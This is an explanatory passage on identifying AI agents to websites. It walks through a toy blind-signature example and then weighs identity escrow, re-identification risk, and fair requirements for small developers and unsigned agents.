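A *blind signature* lets an issuer sign a token without seeing it. Suppose an identity service has checked Rail Helper and wants to give its agents tokens that websites will accept. The service uses Bob's toy keys, 7 private and 3 public, and each result is the remainder after dividing by 33.

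1. The agent chooses 14 as its token and 2 as a secret number.
2. It raises 2 to the third power to get 8, multiplies 8 by 14 and sends the remainder, 13, to the service.
3. The service raises 13 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 7.
4. The agent finds the number that leaves 7 when doubled. This is 20, because 40 leaves a remainder of 7.

The number 20 is the service's normal signature on 14, the same one that Bob put on his message to Alice, and a website can check it as Alice did. If the website later shows the service 14 and 20, the service can't tell which customer used them, because it saw only 13 and 7.

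Apple and Cloudflare already use blind signatures to spare people some of the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. For agents, a service could issue each operator 1,000 blindly signed tokens a day, and websites could accept each token once. This would limit the number of requests without revealing who made them.

Nobody could use a blindly signed token to find the operator of an agent that caused damage, so blind signatures suit timetable searches but not large payments.

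Another design encrypts the operator's name in the credential, so that an authorised body can read it but websites can't. To make abuse harder, the designers could split the decryption key between a court and an independent registry, so that neither could read the name alone. The two could still collude, or a new government could take control of both. Any system that lets somebody identify wrongdoers also lets them identify innocent people, so users have to rely on the rules and the people who apply them.

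Hiding an operator's name may not keep the operator anonymous. Suppose a registry has 10,000 operators, and a credential reveals only the operator's country and type of business. If one operator in 50 is in that country and one in 20 of those is in that business, only ten candidates remain. The time of the request or the agent's writing style might narrow them down to one.

### Small developers and unsigned agents

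Registration, audits, insurance and pledged money are easier for large companies to afford. A £20,000 pledge is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with £20 million, but it would probably stop a student or a volunteer project from running an agent. Large companies might even welcome the rule for that reason.

It would be better to base the requirements on what an agent is allowed to do than on the size of its developer. Exempting every small developer would be simple but risky, because a small developer's agent can also do a lot of damage. An agent that only reads public pages might need no registration. One that spends up to £100 could have a cheap credential and a low limit, while one that moves large sums would need a verified owner and insurance. Small developers could also share an insurance policy, as members of some professions do.

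Some unsigned agents are harmful, but others are experiments, programs that people run on their own computers, or tools that help disabled people use websites. A rule against all unsigned agents would shut these out too. It would also encourage operators to make their agents look like human visitors, which could leave website owners knowing less about their visitors than before. Public services have a particular reason to be careful, because a person who can't use an online benefits form without an unsigned agent may have no other way to apply.
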